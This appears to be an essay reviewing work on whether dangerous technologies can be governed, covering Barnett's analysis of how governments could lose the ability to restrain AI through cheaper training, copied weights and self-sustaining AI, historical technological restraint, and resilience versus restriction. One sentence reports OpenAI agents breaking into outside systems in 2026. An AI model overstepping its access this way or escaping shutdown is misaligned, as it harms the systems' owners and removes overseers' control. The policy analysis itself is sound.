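In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom says too little about how people come to want mass destruction. The title refers to a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Chinese revolutionaries kill her father and persecute her. Ćirković proposes that totalitarian rule creates many people like her, so heavy surveillance could increase the number of attackers governments have to catch. The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it.

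Ćirković would instead map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones. Biologists did roughly this with mirror bacteria, perhaps decades before anyone could make them. The method will miss some dangers, and a detailed map could help an attacker. Still, it lets governments concentrate on a few laboratories and suppliers, and Bostrom too suggests starting with such targeted measures. Hanson warns more broadly that anyone who justifies stronger government with an unlikely disaster should also consider the unlikely disasters that stronger government could cause.

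### How the option to restrain AI could disappear

A risk can also start out controllable and become less so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agreed that they should. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The paper assumes a system in which states ban training runs above a set amount of computation, keep AI chips in monitored data centers, limit some research and inspect one another. It lists 15 developments that could make this system much harder or impossible to run.

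| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training; entirely new AI methods; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across many small sites; failed research limits; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
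| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitors; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

The "reversible" label can be misleading. A state that refuses inspection can later allow it, but someone may train a dangerous model there in the meantime. Barnett judges that eight of the other developments could lead directly to such a model.

Developing a frontier AI model is almost irreversible, even if the company never releases it, because training normally leaves many copies on different machines. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no one yet knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so governments would have to watch far more computers once it has been trained.

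Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a more harmful one. Developers already use AI in much of their own research, so whether governments still have time to act depends partly on what "substantially" means.

Efficiency gains gradually undermine any limit based on computing power. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a training run needs N₀ chips now and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will need only N chips after log(N₀/N) ÷ log(r) years. The table starts with a run that needs 10,000 chips.

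| Yearly reduction | Time until 10 chips are enough | Chips needed after a four-year rulemaking |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | About 120 |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 1 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | Less than 1 |

Inspectors could find a building with 10,000 chips, but 10 chips would fit in a closet. The calculation assumes that chips do not improve and that every training run takes the same time. Faster chips would shorten these times. The times would be longer if some efficiency gains work only in very large runs or if further gains become harder to find. Limits on research could also lengthen them. If the number of chips needed fell only 1.5-fold each year, going from 10,000 to 10 would take about 17 years.

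A legal threshold would have to fall just as quickly to keep covering equally capable models, by two-thirds a year under the low estimate and by over 98 percent under the high one. Officials also cannot tell whether they have 20 months or six years. Barnett says nobody can identify a clear point of no return in advance, and therefore recommends acting early. The suggested first steps are fairly cheap. They include tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated, and developing ways to monitor how data centers use their chips.

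The list shows how control could fail, but not how likely that is. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that AI capabilities can grow faster than the means of controlling them while control remains adequate, and that evidence for one step toward catastrophe is not evidence for the rest. This is a fair objection to treating the loss of control as settled, but a much weaker one to tracking chips, since governments would lose little if tracking proved unnecessary.

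### Technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. The project looks for counterexamples to a common argument for fatalism, that someone will always build a technology if it is valuable enough.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies. Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight could be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most of the research. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety rules made American plants roughly ten times as expensive to build. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers but,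 mainly for ethical reasons, did not do so until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases show that social disapproval, backed by regulation, can hold back something very valuable. AI Impacts thinks some of this restraint led to many deaths, so the cases are not necessarily successes. Regulators also had a reason to be cautious, because the public blames them when they approve something harmful but rarely when they block something useful.

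AI Impacts' main doubt about its own evidence is that much of the benefit would have gone to the public, so perhaps no company or government was strongly tempted. AI companies, by contrast, expect to keep much of what they earn. Partial restraint might also help less with AI than with nuclear power, where halving the number of plants roughly halves the risk of an accident. If one AI system could endanger the whole world, stopping half the developers might not reduce the risk much.

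The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

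Some of Maas's examples have little to do with restraint. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. In other cases the technology was too expensive or had no clear use. Maas also accepts that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. Some abandoned projects would have taken years to produce anything useful, whereas AI developers can sell each new model along the way.

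The evidence shows that people sometimes choose not to build a technology they could build. It is much weaker evidence that a technology can be stopped once it is profitable, because in most of these cases someone acted before a large industry had formed.

### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues for putting less effort into stopping the spread of AI and more into resilience. Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it. A model has no way to determine whether a request for a persuasive email comes from a marketer or a thief, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message.

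Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on who can have powerful AI will fail as training becomes cheaper, and that governments will respond with increasingly harsh controls. Relying on restriction also creates a single point of failure. If someone steals one model's weights, a country that has not prepared in other ways has no protection left. If most businesses depend on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all.

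A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, applies the same reasoning to biology. Attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so better DNA screening would help whether or not they used AI. The essay also argues that software defenders have long benefited from tools that find flaws faster than any person can, even though attackers could download them too.

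Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Barnett that cheaper training weakens restrictions. Barnett concludes that governments should act before restrictions weaken, while Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not depend on them. Which approach is better depends on whether society could recover from the first serious failure. It has recovered from many computer worms, but it might not survive a mirror bacterium or a model that nobody could shut down. Resilience is therefore the better main strategy for harms that people can contain and repair, but a poor substitute for prevention where a single failure could be irreversible.

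Their optimism about keeping AI under control also looks weaker than it did in 2025. They expected companies to give a system important responsibilities only after it had proved reliable in less critical work. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems during testing and ordinary use.

Restriction and resilience can also work together. The follow-up estimates that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most. Slammer's victims had about six months to install a patch, and many did not. A short delay helps only if someone is ready to use it, and the follow-up acknowledges that testing models before release could give defenders such a head start.

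### What the historical record hides

History can make governments look less able to control technology than they are. The radioactive dust weapons that three governments abandoned are much less well known than the hydrogen bomb. Maas adds that when people do find such a case, they often assume the technology would never have worked. A count of famous technologies will therefore understate how often people abandon or decide not to pursue a technology. Someone looking for restraint can also make the opposite mistake by counting projects that failed for lack of money.

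Another bias makes governments look more capable than they are, because nobody would be left to record a failure that killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur. If 1,000 civilizations each faced a 1 percent chance of extinction every year, about 450 would remain after 80 years. Their historians would find no extinction in their own records, and might all conclude that their governments had managed the danger well.

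Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes how much this matters. Survival is more likely when the risk is low, so surviving is still some evidence of safety. But 80 safe years are only modestly reassuring. Someone who at first thought a 1 percent annual risk and no risk equally likely would, after those years, still put the chance that the risk is 1 percent at about 31 percent.

The effect is also strongest for complete extinction. A pandemic or nuclear war that killed 15 percent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so its absence from the record is better evidence of how likely such an event is. This bias affects estimates of how often catastrophes happen, while the neglect of abandoned technologies affects estimates of how often people choose restraint, so there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

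### Can't, can't alone, or won't

People who call a risk ungovernable may mean that no government can control it, that no government can do so alone, or that governments could control it but will not. These claims call for different responses, and officials can look for evidence of each.

| Claim | Signs that it is true | Signs that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| No government can | Small groups can cause the harm with common materials; copies are already public; determined governments have tried controls and failed | The activity needs a scarce input; realistic tests catch nearly all attempts; defenses keep the damage small |
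| No government can alone | Work moves abroad when one country restricts it; foreign rivals are close behind | One country controls a chokepoint; its ban slows the work everywhere |
| Governments could but will not | Officials leave existing powers unused; cheap measures go unfunded; deadlines pass without a technical reason | Governments enforce the measure even when it is costly or unpopular |

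Only a serious attempt to control something can provide good evidence that no government can. The United States spent years trying to restrict encryption software, and determined users got it anyway. Nobody has tried as hard to make every DNA supplier screen its orders, so the gaps in screening mostly reflect how much governments have been willing to do.

It is harder to tell whether a government is unwilling to act or unable to act alone. Bostrom points out that both superpowers acknowledged the danger of nuclear war for decades but never removed most of the risk. Either could reasonably say that disarming alone was unsafe. A better test is how a government responds when a rival offers limits that both sides can verify. If it refuses, or never tries to develop the necessary inspections, it is probably unwilling.

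Narayanan and Kapoor offer one reason governments neglect resilience measures they could afford. Building resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and many others to work together, whereas a president can impose a restriction alone. The restriction also puts most of the cost on the companies that created the risk. A government may therefore choose a dramatic restriction that works poorly, even when duller resilience measures would work better.

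Governments' ability to control a technology can also change over time. Training a frontier AI model still takes thousands of chips from a few suppliers, so governments can control it, though probably not for long unless the United States and China cooperate. Once someone has published a dangerous model that runs on a few chips, governments may be unable to control its use. An uncontrollable risk can also become manageable. Bostrom notes that a vulnerability closes if someone invents an affordable protection against it, so a government that cannot prevent a harm today still has good reason to pay for research on defenses.
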